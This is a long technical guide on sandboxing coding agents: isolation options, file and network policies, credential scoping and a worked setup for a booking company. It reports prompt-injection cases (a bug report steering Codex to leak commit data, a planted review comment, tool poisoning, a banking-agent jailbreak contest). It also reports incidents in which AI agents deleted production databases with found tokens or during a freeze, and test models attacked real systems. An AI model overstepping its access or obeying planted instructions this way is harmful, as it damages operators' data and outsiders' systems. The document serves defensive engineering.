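The table estimates the total start-up time for a task that runs 400 commands when the harness starts a fresh sandbox for each. It multiplies Wang and Zheng's approximate start-up times by 400. The last row uses *Readie* (2026), in which a sandbox for agents became ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a prepared environment.

| Isolation | One start | 400 starts | Compatibility | Upkeep |
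|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (Landlock and seccomp) | 6 ms | 2.4 s | Common build tools work once they have scratch folders; needs a recent Linux kernel | Host kernel, file and network rules |
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | 12 s | Similar, but some tools need exceptions | Host kernel, file and network rules |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms | 40 s | A full Linux system, if the host supports virtualisation | Guest kernel, images, Firecracker |
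| gVisor | 200 ms | 80 s | Slower, with some failures, for tools that make many or unusual system calls | Images, gVisor |
| Docker container, without administrator rights | 300 ms | 2 min | Most Linux software | Images, Docker, host kernel |
| Hosted sandbox restored from a snapshot | 290–420 ms | 1.9–2.8 min | Depends on the isolation underneath | Mostly the provider's job |

These times are approximate. Wang and Zheng describe measurements only for their own tool Sandlock and an ordinary Docker installation. *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which would raise Firecracker's total to a minute or more.

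Start-up time is a poor reason to choose weaker isolation for long, unattended work, though it matters more when a developer is waiting for a quick answer. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average when Claude Code worked on 144 software tasks. At that rate, 400 commands take 27 to 40 minutes, and starting a new Docker container for each would add about two minutes, or 5% to 8%.

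Most agents also need files and installed packages to survive from one command to the next, so developers usually keep one sandbox open for the whole task. *Readie* found that agents imported new packages after their first turn in 30.8% of sessions. Keeping the sandbox open also means it has to start only once per task. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared containers, hosted sandboxes and cloud virtual machines. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110, but runs of 150 actions took between 23.4 and 42.5 seconds, less than a twofold difference. These times exclude the model's own thinking. Hosted sandboxes started fastest, but the researchers work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes.

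With a remote machine, the delay on each command can matter more than the start-up time. An extra 100 milliseconds per command adds 40 seconds to the 400-command task.

Large images can add more delay than any of these figures. The images in Zheng and colleagues' tests averaged 3.5 GB, and preparing the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total task time, even with the images already downloaded. Most of that time went on changing file ownership in the image so that the container could run without administrator rights. A deployer who finds containers slow should shrink the image or prepare sandboxes in advance before accepting weaker isolation.

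### Speed and compatibility once running

Isolation can also slow the work itself. In Wang and Zheng's tests, the Redis database ran at full speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Redis handles many small network requests, so the slowdown may be quite different for a compiler or a test suite.

Developers will soon switch off a sandbox that breaks their tools, so compatibility affects security. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 usability tests on five microVM sandboxes for macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the tool the paper introduces, passed 19, while the other three passed 12. Those three have somewhat different purposes, so the scores aren't a general ranking, but developers can expect some ordinary tasks to fail.

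Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's built-in operating-system sandbox and suggests running Docker commands outside it. This is dangerous with an unattended agent, because access to Docker on the host can give it control of the whole machine. A project whose tests need Docker is better off in a microVM with its own copy of Docker.

### Laptops, build servers and strangers' code

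On a developer's laptop, an operating-system sandbox around the whole harness is a sensible default. It starts quickly, needs no images and lets the agent use the developer's installed tools. A microVM is better for an unfamiliar repository or a long unattended run.

A shared build server handles work from several people and often holds the organisation's secrets. Each job should run in its own sandbox, which the server should delete when the job ends. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends gVisor or Kata for agent-generated code, with one disposable sandbox per session. Reusing a sandbox could expose the next user to anything an attacker left in it. An ordinary container is easier to justify on a server that runs only reviewed code from employees, but an agent's code has not been reviewed when it first runs.

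A service that runs code from strangers should give each customer a separate microVM. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs over their own tool for this purpose. Andronchik and Lokhmakov provide only partial support, because they assumed a single operator running untrusted code and did not test whether one customer could attack another.

### What the agent may read and write

Reading files can do as much harm as writing them if the agent can also send data out, but people setting a file policy tend to think about writing first. According to Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026, commands in Claude Code's built-in sandbox could by default write only in the project folder but read almost all files on the computer. Those files could include login keys, browser data and other clients' code.

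The same documentation's remedy is to block reading of the home directory, then allow the project folder again. A deployer can test the rule with a command that tries to read a harmless file elsewhere in the home directory. Anthropic's settings for allowed and denied paths also combine across the organisation, the user and the project. A user can therefore add a writable folder that the organisation never intended, so a deployer should check the combined settings.

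For the booking company, a reasonable file policy looks like this:

| Files | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and tests | Yes | Yes |
| A private temporary folder | Yes | Yes |
| Compilers, system libraries | Yes | No |
| Build workflows, the agent's instruction file | Yes | Only after approval |
| Git's settings and automatic scripts | Yes | No |
| The harness's own settings and list of tool servers | Yes | No |
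| Home directory, login keys, other projects | No | No |
| Control connections to Docker or other services on the host | No | No |

Some paths inside the project stay read-only because other programs act on their contents. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex protects the whole `.git` folder and its own settings folders. A commit writes to `.git`, so the agent can't make one unless it runs the commit outside that restriction. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which runs a whole program inside a sandbox, blocks writes only to Git's configuration and automatic scripts, shell start-up files and several Claude Code settings. The booking company's agent has to commit its own fixes, so the narrower rule suits it better.

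### Limits on memory, processors and processes

An agent can do harm without touching a forbidden file, for example by filling the disk or starting so many programs that the machine stops responding. On Linux, *control groups* let an administrator cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs uses. Sandlock can set similar limits without control groups, but Wang and Zheng say control groups protect better against code that tries to exhaust memory.

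Memory is the hardest limit to choose. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Claude Code itself used about 185 MB, but running a project's tests or installing packages could raise the total to 2–4 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A cap near that average would have killed the task and lost what the agent had worked out so far.

Podala Narasimha's example sandbox has one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. It runs without administrator rights and with a read-only system disk, both good defaults. The memory limit would be too low for the heavier tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so the example's numbers are best read as a template to adjust.

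A low memory cap does less harm when the harness and the commands it runs have separate limits. If a test run uses too much memory, the kernel kills only that run, and the agent can read the error and try a smaller set of tests. The cap also needs to leave room for repeated attempts, because at least 85% of the tasks included three or more consecutive runs of the same test command, and leftover memory sometimes built up between runs.

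Processor time is less of a problem. The agents used less than 14% of one processor on average, but short peaks went above 175%, so two processors are a reasonable starting point. Limiting the number of processes has almost no downside, but only one of the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested had a finite limit by default.

### What eleven harnesses provide

Barbaste and colleagues' July 2026 comparison found no common standard for isolation.

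| Isolation | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Built-in sandbox that the user must switch on | Claude Code |
| Depends on where the deployer chooses to run commands | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None built in | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

Codex applies its sandbox in its normal modes. With Gemini CLI, a deployer should confirm that the sandbox is active before relying on it. The third group can use containers or remote machines, but Hermes has no operating-system isolation when it runs commands locally. OpenCode uses the word "sandbox" for separate working copies of a repository, which keep branches apart but don't stop a command from reading the rest of the disk.

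The list is already slightly out of date. In October, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Agenten-Sandbox* that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes, though each left gaps.

Pi's developers deliberately left out a built-in sandbox, arguing in the documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That concern is reasonable, because users may give an agent more freedom if it is labelled "sandboxed". But the argument only holds if users set up a proper boundary themselves, and many will run the agent without one. Pi supports sandboxes as add-ons, including a microVM.

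### What a sandbox may leave uncovered

A *per-command sandbox*, such as the one built into Claude Code, isolates each shell command but not the harness. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, its tool servers and its *hooks* (scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points) all run directly on the host, outside the sandbox. Permission rules still apply to the file tools. Codex has a similar gap for tool servers.

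Anthropic says that the per-command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs. A container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime can hold the whole harness, including hooks and any tool servers it starts. A tool server on another machine needs its own limits.

Putting everything inside one boundary leaves the harness's login beside the code it runs. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) offers an alternative for Claude Code, Codex and Pi, in which the harness sends every command to a separate Linux sandbox that can access only approved folders and network addresses. This can keep the harness's login away from the commands, but a deployer still has to check where hooks and tool servers run. For stronger separation, the deployer can also put the harness in its own container.

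A sandbox can also fail to start. If a required component is missing, Claude Code's documented default is to show a warning and run commands without the sandbox. If the agent is running unattended, nobody will see the warning. A deployer should turn on the setting that makes a missing sandbox a fatal error, and the one that stops the agent from asking to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox.

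Files the agent writes can cause harm outside the sandbox after the run ends. For example, Git can run scripts from a project's `.git` folder when somebody makes a commit. If an agent could write such a script, the developer's copy of Git might later run it with the developer's full access. Editors, shells and the harness also load settings from files. The file policy therefore protects these paths even though they are inside the project.

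On Linux, Anthropic's runtime decides which paths to block when it starts, so it doesn't reliably cover repositories or settings that the agent creates later. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens, so it also covers later files. After an unattended run, Anthropic advises reviewing the writable paths and, on Linux, anything the session created. Deleting the whole sandbox and keeping only the proposed code change removes most of these leftovers, but the change can still contain a script that runs automatically.

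Isolation also doesn't remove access that the deployer has granted. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an agent with too many permissions still has all its credentials inside a container or microVM. A production password still works from there if the network allows the connection.

### The booking company's setup

The agent reads untrusted input and often works unattended, so the company starts a new microVM for each bug report and runs the whole harness inside it. Each microVM contains a fresh copy of the repository, the necessary compilers and a throwaway database. It has no connection to the host's folders or Docker.

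Inside the microVM, a per-command sandbox applies the file policy. This second layer stops a command from changing the harness's settings, which the microVM alone would allow. The company sets the run to stop if either layer fails to start.

The starting limits are two processors, 8 GB of memory, 20 GB of disk space, 1,000 processes and two hours. Commands may use up to 6 GB of the memory, leaving the rest for the harness and the guest system. These figures are invented, with some margin above the peaks that Zheng and colleagues measured. The company should adjust them after watching its own tasks for a few weeks.

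If the company starts one microVM for each of its 60 bug fixes a week, startup takes about six seconds a week at 100 milliseconds each, or 18 seconds at 300. Upkeep will take far more effort, because somebody has to be responsible for the microVM image, rebuild it when a security update appears, and check that the build server is using the new version.

When a task ends, the company keeps the proposed branch and the logs and deletes everything else. A developer who wants to try the branch before reviewing it runs it in another sandbox, because on a laptop the agent's code would have the access that the microVM blocked.

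## Restricting network access

A microVM with an open internet connection protects the host's files but not the files inside the microVM. The booking company's agent has to read the company's source code, so with an open connection it could send that code to any address. *Egress control* limits which outside addresses a program can contact.

Anthropic's sandbox documentation explains that file isolation and egress control depend on each other. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out a developer's login keys, while one with unrestricted file access could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and get network access through it.

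Network connections also expose the agent to outside text, which can contain malicious instructions. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a prompt injection in a bug report makes Codex send details of the latest commit to a stranger's server. The leak requires private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, all at once. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting such tasks into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that text. The booking company can't avoid private data or untrusted text, because its agent fixes customer-reported bugs in the company's own code, but it can restrict the agent's ability to send data out.

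### How a proxy enforces an allowlist

A *proxy* is a program that makes network connections for other programs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, once somebody turns it on, handles connections like this:

1. The operating system removes the direct route. On Linux, commands run in a separate network space with no link to the real network. On macOS, the sandbox blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
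2. Claude Code runs the proxy outside the sandbox and sets variables that direct tools such as npm and git to it.
3. A tool asks the proxy to connect it to a host, which it identifies by name.
4. The proxy compares the name with its lists of allowed and denied hosts. It always refuses a denied host. If the host is on neither list, a person or a classifier may decide, or the settings may rule it out.
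5. The proxy looks up the numeric address behind an allowed name. It refuses names that lead only to the machine itself or to the internal service that cloud machines query for their own settings.
6. If the host passes, the proxy opens the connection and relays the data.

The first step provides most of the restriction, because a program that ignores the variables has no route and cannot connect. Most database drivers ignore them, so their connections fail even when the database is on the allowlist.

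The address behind a name can also change between the check and the connection. Codex checks addresses as well as names, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. Where the threat matters, OpenAI recommends a second control at a lower level of the network. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up each allowed name once, at startup, and keeps that address for the whole run, so it can't support wildcard entries.

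Products also interpret the same allowlist entry differently. A plain domain name matches only itself in Codex, but it also covers every subdomain in Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. A deployer who copies an allowlist from Codex to Copilot may therefore allow access to more domains than they intended.

### What the proxy can't see

Most web traffic is encrypted, and by default Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt it. The proxy allows or blocks each connection based only on the hostname, which the program inside the sandbox supplies. Anthropic warns that code could use this to reach a host outside the allowlist.

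An agent can also send data out through a permitted site without any trickery. GitHub hosts the company's code, but anyone with an account can upload there, and the proxy sees the same hostname whether the agent is fetching a library or sending a secret to a stranger's project. The preset lists contain many such sites. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the default list for cloud sessions includes GitHub's snippet-sharing site, Google's cloud storage and every Amazon Web Services subdomain. OpenAI's "common dependencies" preset has about 70 domains, including all of GitHub. These lists make it easier to install software, but a deployer with private code should check who can upload to each site.

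A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply finer rules. The deployer installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox, and the proxy can then check the path and type of each request before encrypting it again. The proxy needs strong protection because it can also read every password that passes through it. Claude Code has an experimental decryption setting, but it doesn't filter content, so Anthropic points deployers who need inspection to a custom proxy.

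Codex cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's Codex, can limit requests to the types that normally fetch data, which blocks ordinary uploads. A request to fetch a page can still send some data out in its address.

### Four network settings

| Setting for the agent's commands | What it permits | What can still go wrong | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Editing and testing with installed tools | The harness still sends code to the model provider | Most bug fixes |
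| Package mirror only | Installing packages from a server the organisation runs | A bad package, or a flaw in the mirror | Work that needs new dependencies |
| Allowlist | Contact with named services | Uploads to permitted sites, and instructions in what they return | Work that depends on a particular service |
| Open access | Contact with any address | Leaks, planted instructions and harm to outsiders | Rarely justified for unattended work |

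A *package mirror* holds copies of public packages. If it offers only approved versions, an agent that invents a package name gets an error instead of an attacker's code. The agent should be able to download from the mirror but not publish to it.

The mirror usually has its own internet connection, so it is part of the boundary. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models in a supposedly isolated test reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's package-caching product. JFrog has since fixed the flaw. Patching the mirror promptly helps, but it can't protect against flaws that nobody has reported. A safer arrangement uses one server to download packages from the internet and a second, with no outside connection, to receive approved copies. The agent can contact only the second server.

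### Installing first, then working offline

Most agents need the network mainly to install dependencies, so the deployer can install them before the agent starts. In Codex cloud, for example, a setup script runs with full internet access and any secrets it needs. The system then removes those secrets and, by default, closes the connection before the agent starts and reads the bug report.

Setup still needs limits, because the packages' install scripts run while the network is open and the secrets are present. An agent could also edit the dependency list or the setup script, and the next setup would run the change with network access. The booking company should run setup from the main branch, where a person has reviewed both files, and allow setup to contact only the mirror.

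The main inconvenience is when the agent needs a package that setup didn't install. *Readie*'s figure for packages imported mid-session suggests this could happen often, although some of those packages may already have been installed. Installing a generous set of packages beforehand covers many cases. For the rest, the agent can request the package, and a person can approve it and rerun setup.

Claude Code's cloud sessions also run a setup script first, then save a snapshot and reuse it for about a week. Unlike Codex, however, Claude Code applies one network setting to both setup and session, so package installation fails if the deployer chooses no network.

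GitHub's firewall doesn't apply to setup steps, so Copilot has open network access during setup and is limited to an allowlist during its agent phase. Sandlock can restrict access partway through a single run by cutting off the network when it detects that the test program has started.

### What the products do by default

Default network access differs between products, and even between the local and cloud versions of the same product. This table is based on the makers' documentation as of the month shown.

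| Product | Default network access for commands | Outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's machine (June 2026) | Off | Tool servers; the web search tool, which uses stored results |
| Codex cloud (May 2026) | Off once the agent starts | Setup |
| Claude Code on a developer's machine (October 2026) | No sandbox limit until the user turns the sandbox on; then an empty allowlist | Web tools, tool servers, hooks |
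| Claude Code cloud sessions (July 2026) | A preset list of registries, code hosts and cloud services | GitHub operations, which use a separate proxy; connectors to outside tools |
| Copilot cloud agent (August 2026) | A preset list, mostly package and container registries | Tool servers, setup steps |

Codex has the strictest default, but it is easy to undo because network access and the proxy are separate settings. Turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access. In Claude Code, the mode that bypasses permission checks also allows connections to hosts outside the allowlist, unless the deployer turns on a strict-allowlist setting or its equivalent for administrators. An unattended deployment should always have one of these two settings on.

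GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past its firewall. When the firewall does block a request, the pull request shows reviewers the address and the command that tried to reach it. An unexpected address may be the first sign of a planted instruction.

A larger organisation also has to stop individual projects from widening the allowlist. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes controls that let administrators keep the firewall on everywhere, add an internal package registry and prevent projects from adding their own entries. By default, each project makes these choices itself. Anthropic's cloud sessions have no organisation-wide allowlist.

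### Test environments with an open connection

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems from test environments that should have had no internet access. The environments were connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to escape from them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents after a review of 141,006 test runs. Each test gave a model a fictional hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the environments were connected to the internet without either company knowing. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows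 of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

The first review missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

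Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had also explained away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. Researchers replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 had published the package. Clearer signs that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

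In a simulation based on that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates don't apply to an agent that fixes bugs, because the models were asked to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such harmful actions unlikely in ordinary use. The network mistake applies much more widely, since any company can forget about a connection on a build server.

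Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened with proper isolation. This is plausible because every run depended on the open connection. However, the Artifactory flaw shows that a correctly configured boundary can also fail.

The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fictional. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still makes sense if the isolation fails. Partners must also verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection allowed is to the model itself.

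### The booking company's allowlist

The company's agent needs four destinations.

| Destination | Who can connect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror, download only | Setup | The project needs its listed packages |
| Model provider | The harness | The agent can't run without the model |
| A proxy for the company's own repository | The agent's commands | The agent has to push its branch and open a pull request |
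| A read-only web service for staging | The agent's commands | Some bugs depend on the data, and these records are made up |

The microVM's firewall allows access to the package mirror during setup and blocks it before the agent starts. Setup keeps a local copy of the packages so that the agent can reinstall them offline. The per-command sandbox blocks the agent's commands from contacting the model provider, which only the harness needs to contact.

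The company doesn't allow access to the whole code-hosting site, because the agent could then upload to other people's projects. Its repository proxy accepts pushes only to branches whose names start with "agent/". Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar proxy, which checks the branch before it forwards a push. Staging needs a web service because an ordinary database driver couldn't connect through the sandbox's proxy.

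The allowlist needs no entry for bug reports, because the program that starts each microVM copies the report in. Public package registries, web search and production systems also stay off the list. The agent might occasionally do better with online documentation, but every page would be another source of untrusted text.

Data can still leave in two ways: the model provider receives code with every request, and the agent could write a secret into its branch. Only colleagues could read that secret in the company's private repository, but an open-source project would publish it immediately, so the project's proxy should scan each push.

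Before each run, a short script tests the connections from inside the sandbox, running the same way the agent's commands will. It tries to reach a server that the company owns but that isn't on the allowed list, once by name and once by numeric address, and both attempts must fail. It then tries to contact the staging service. This attempt must succeed, because otherwise the earlier failures might only mean that the script is broken. Tool servers and hooks can have different network routes, so the company tests those separately. If any result is wrong, the run doesn't start. Typing the test at Claude Code's shell prompt would prove little, since commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox.

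## Giving the agent only the credentials it needs

A *credential* is a secret, such as a password or key, that proves to a service who is calling. Coding agents mostly use *tokens*, which are strings of characters that a service issues with particular rights. Anyone who sends a valid token gets those rights.

A sandbox can't check whether the agent is using a token well. Suppose the booking company's agent runs in its microVM with a short allowlist, but somebody has left it a token that can delete any database at the company's hosting provider. If the allowlist includes the provider, the agent can delete a database with one well-formed request, which the provider accepts because the token is valid. The agent doesn't have to leave its sandbox to do this, since the deletion happens on the provider's computers. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent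 with a limit of $100 per transaction makes a $500 charge through a payment service it is allowed to contact, and the sandbox lets the request through.

### A production database deleted with a valid token

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database this way. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential mismatch in the staging environment. Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (2026) reports that the agent then found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held both the production database and its backups.

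PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the company had created the token for routine work on domain names and hadn't known it could delete production volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

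The token's permissions were too broad. A token for managing domain names should not have been able to delete storage, and a token available to a staging task should not have worked in production. Either limit would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent was trying to do. A network allowlist might not have helped, because the staging work probably needed access to Railway too.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The user, Jason Lemkin, said this happened during a "code and action freeze". The agent evidently still had permission to change the database. Suspending its write access would have enforced the freeze.

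### Issuing credentials for one task

A deployer can work through these steps for each service the agent uses:

1. Give each agent its own account. If it borrows a developer's account, the logs can't show which of them acted, and nobody can shut the agent out without also shutting out the developer.
2. Grant reading, writing, deleting and deploying separately. Also look for edits that have the same effect as a deletion. Podala Narasimha's example policy stops an agent from deleting a running service and from setting its number of copies to zero.
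3. Limit each token to one repository or service, and to one task.
4. Make the token expire soon after the task should end, and cancel it if the task ends early.
5. Keep production secrets off the machine. Before the first run, search the repository and the sandbox image for forgotten tokens, and cancel any that turn up.
6. Keep the remaining secrets outside the sandbox where possible.

For the booking company, the result looks like this:

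| Access | Rights | Duration | Who or what holds the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company repository | Read, push to "agent/" branches, open pull requests | One hour, renewable during the run | Repository proxy |
| Staging, to read | Look up records | The run | Staging web service |
| Staging, to change | Only the operations in an approved plan | 15 minutes | A separate service that a developer switches on |
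| Package mirror | Download | Setup only | Setup program |
| Model provider | Call the model, up to a spending cap | The run | Harness, where the agent's commands can't read it |
| Production and releases | None | None | The existing release process |

Some services offer only tokens that grant full access. For these, the company can keep the token in a small separate program that lets the agent perform only a few narrow operations, or it can give the agent no access to the service.

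Multiplying the number of repositories a token opens by the hours it lasts gives a rough measure of its exposure. A token for one repository and one hour has an exposure of 1 repository-hour. A token for all 40 of the company's repositories, valid for 90 days, would have an exposure of $40 \times 90 \times 24 = 86{,}400$ repository-hours. Sixty one-hour tokens a week, each for one repository, add up to about 770 repository-hours over the same 90 days.

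This measure treats repositories and hours as interchangeable, but limiting each protects against different things. A thief can copy a repository within minutes, so a one-hour limit does little against theft during the run. Expiry helps more with tokens that leak later, from an old log or, as at PocketOS, a forgotten file. Limiting the token to one repository helps in both cases.

### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

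A *credential broker* is a program that adds the secret to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. The booking company's repository proxy can do this job:

1. The agent runs an ordinary push command, which goes to the proxy without a credential.
2. The proxy identifies the run by the microVM's network connection.
3. It checks the repository, the branch name and the operation against that run's rights.
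4. If they match, it gets a one-hour token from the code host, attaches it and forwards the request.
5. It returns the reply without the token.

Runs can last two hours, so the proxy gets a new token when the first expires and stops doing so when the run ends.

Podala Narasimha recommends the same arrangement for tool servers. The servers hold the credentials behind a gateway that checks each request, and the agent cannot directly reach the systems the servers control. The recommendation is based on a design argument, not measurements.

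A broker doesn't stop the agent from misusing its access. A hijacked agent could still push bad code to its own branch until the run ends, so the rights it gets through the broker must stay narrow. The broker is also a valuable target because it can obtain tokens for every run. It should be on a machine that the agent's code can't access.

### Letting the agent propose but not merge

Permission to push code usually covers a whole repository, so the company relies on branch protection to keep the agent's unapproved changes off the main branch. The company should set the code host to block direct pushes and force-pushes to that branch, and to allow a merge only after the tests pass and a person approves the pull request.

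This protection can fail in three ways. Some hosts let certain accounts bypass the rules, and the agent's account must not be one of them. On some hosts, any account that can push can also approve, so the rule should require approval from a named group of people. Otherwise, two agents could approve each other's changes. The host should also cancel an approval after any new commit, because the reviewer hasn't seen the new code.

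Branch protection doesn't cover what happens before the merge. Many projects build and test every branch automatically, and the build runs scripts and tests that the agent may have written. If the build server holds a deployment key, the agent's code could use the key without being merged. Builds of unreviewed branches should therefore receive no secrets.

### A review bot that works for the wrong person

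Suppose the company also publishes an open-source calendar library and uses a bot to review pull requests. The bot runs on the build server, which holds the key for publishing new versions of the library. A stranger with no rights in the project opens a pull request and hides instructions for the bot in a comment. If the bot follows them, it could use the key to publish the stranger's code.

The bot is a confused deputy because it has authority from the company but is acting for the stranger. The package registry accepts the bot's request because it checks only whether the key is valid. Making the key expire sooner wouldn't help, since the bot needs only a moment to use it.

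The simplest defence is to give a code-review bot no credentials worth misusing. It needs to read the proposed change and post a comment, neither of which requires the publishing key. It also shouldn't run an outside contributor's code in a job that holds any secret.

Other bots need more access because they act on users' requests. For these, Podala Narasimha recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that the service allows only what both may do. A user with read-only access then can't use the agent to make changes. This doesn't stop a stranger's comment from hijacking a run that a senior developer started, because the run has the senior developer's rights.

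Splitting the work among several agents can hide the influence of untrusted text. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a comment planted by a stranger influences a reviewer agent's summary. A second agent relies on that summary when it deploys the code, though it never reads the comment itself. A summary of untrusted text is still untrusted, so deployment should depend on a person's approval or a fixed check.

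### Permissions that outlast their task

An agent that needs extra access for ten minutes may keep it for the rest of the day. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a program between the model and its tools that removes access the agent no longer needs. In the paper's main example, an agent adding a timeout setting to one file finds that it must also change a second file.

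1. A written contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request, when each extra permission ends and what it may never do.
2. The agent requests the second file. The contract has a matching rule, so PORTICO issues a *handle*, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the permitted operations.
3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle. It acts on the test result itself and ignores any claim by the model that the work is finished.
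5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never cancelled permissions. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent tried to reuse its old access afterwards, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts, while the other system allowed them. In six further cases, a model received a planted instruction to reuse an expired permission to write a file, alter Git data or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six actions, while the other system carried them out.

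These tests show that cancellation works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice. PORTICO can only control actions that pass through it, so a command with its own route to the network would bypass it. The contract also has to be right, because PORTICO will enforce one that grants too much access.

Old permissions are a problem in existing products too. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight production agents and confirmed on three systems that an agent could reuse a user's consent after the circumstances behind it had changed. Matching permissions more closely to requests reduced the problem without eliminating it. Research has mostly focused on granting access. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 72 dealt with authority, and almost none offered a way to revoke permissions during use or let them expire.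 A deployer should therefore set the expiry at the service that issues the token, so that the token expires even if the harness fails to clean up.

A permission check can also go out of date in seconds. Suppose a developer approves a command that runs a script, and the script changes before the command starts. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. Rashidi includes in this category the Claude Code bug that ran project code before the user had answered the trust question. The remedy is to tie each approval to the exact contents the person saw and to check again immediately before the action. PORTICO needs the same precaution if it handles several requests at once, because otherwise an action it has already permitted can finish after the permission ends.

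### Checking the details of each call

Even a short-lived token may permit too much. For example, a right to make payments covers both $5 and $5,000 unless something checks the amount. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport adds this check with a signed list of the agent's rights and limits. Before each tool call, the harness pauses while fixed rules compare the request with that list, with no model involved in the decision. If the checking service is unavailable, the call is denied by default.

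Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a permissive policy. Under a strict policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

The drop to zero is less impressive than it looks, because Uchibeke describes the strict policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", and a policy that permits no transfers blocks good ones along with bad ones. Another passage describes the policy as allowing transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which would have been a better test. Either way, the contest supports only the narrower claim that a fixed rule still holds after someone has persuaded the model. It doesn't show that the rules can separate good requests from bad ones while useful work continues.

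The contestants also chose which level to attack, and the agent handled bank transfers rather than code. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. The protection depends on the harness calling the checker every time, the checker applying its rules correctly and nobody having stolen the signing keys. The system checks each call separately, so several small permitted transfers could together exceed what the deployer intended.

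Checking commands adds little delay. A check took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network latency, so checking all 400 commands in a long task would add about 21 seconds.

### Connecting tool servers

Each tool server brings its own code and often its own credentials. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source tool servers and reported that 7.2% had ordinary software vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed *tool poisoning*, meaning that the description that tells the model how to use a tool also contains hidden instructions. The poisoning scan required so much manual setup that the researchers chose a random sample of only 83 servers for it, so the 5.5% represents a handful of cases.

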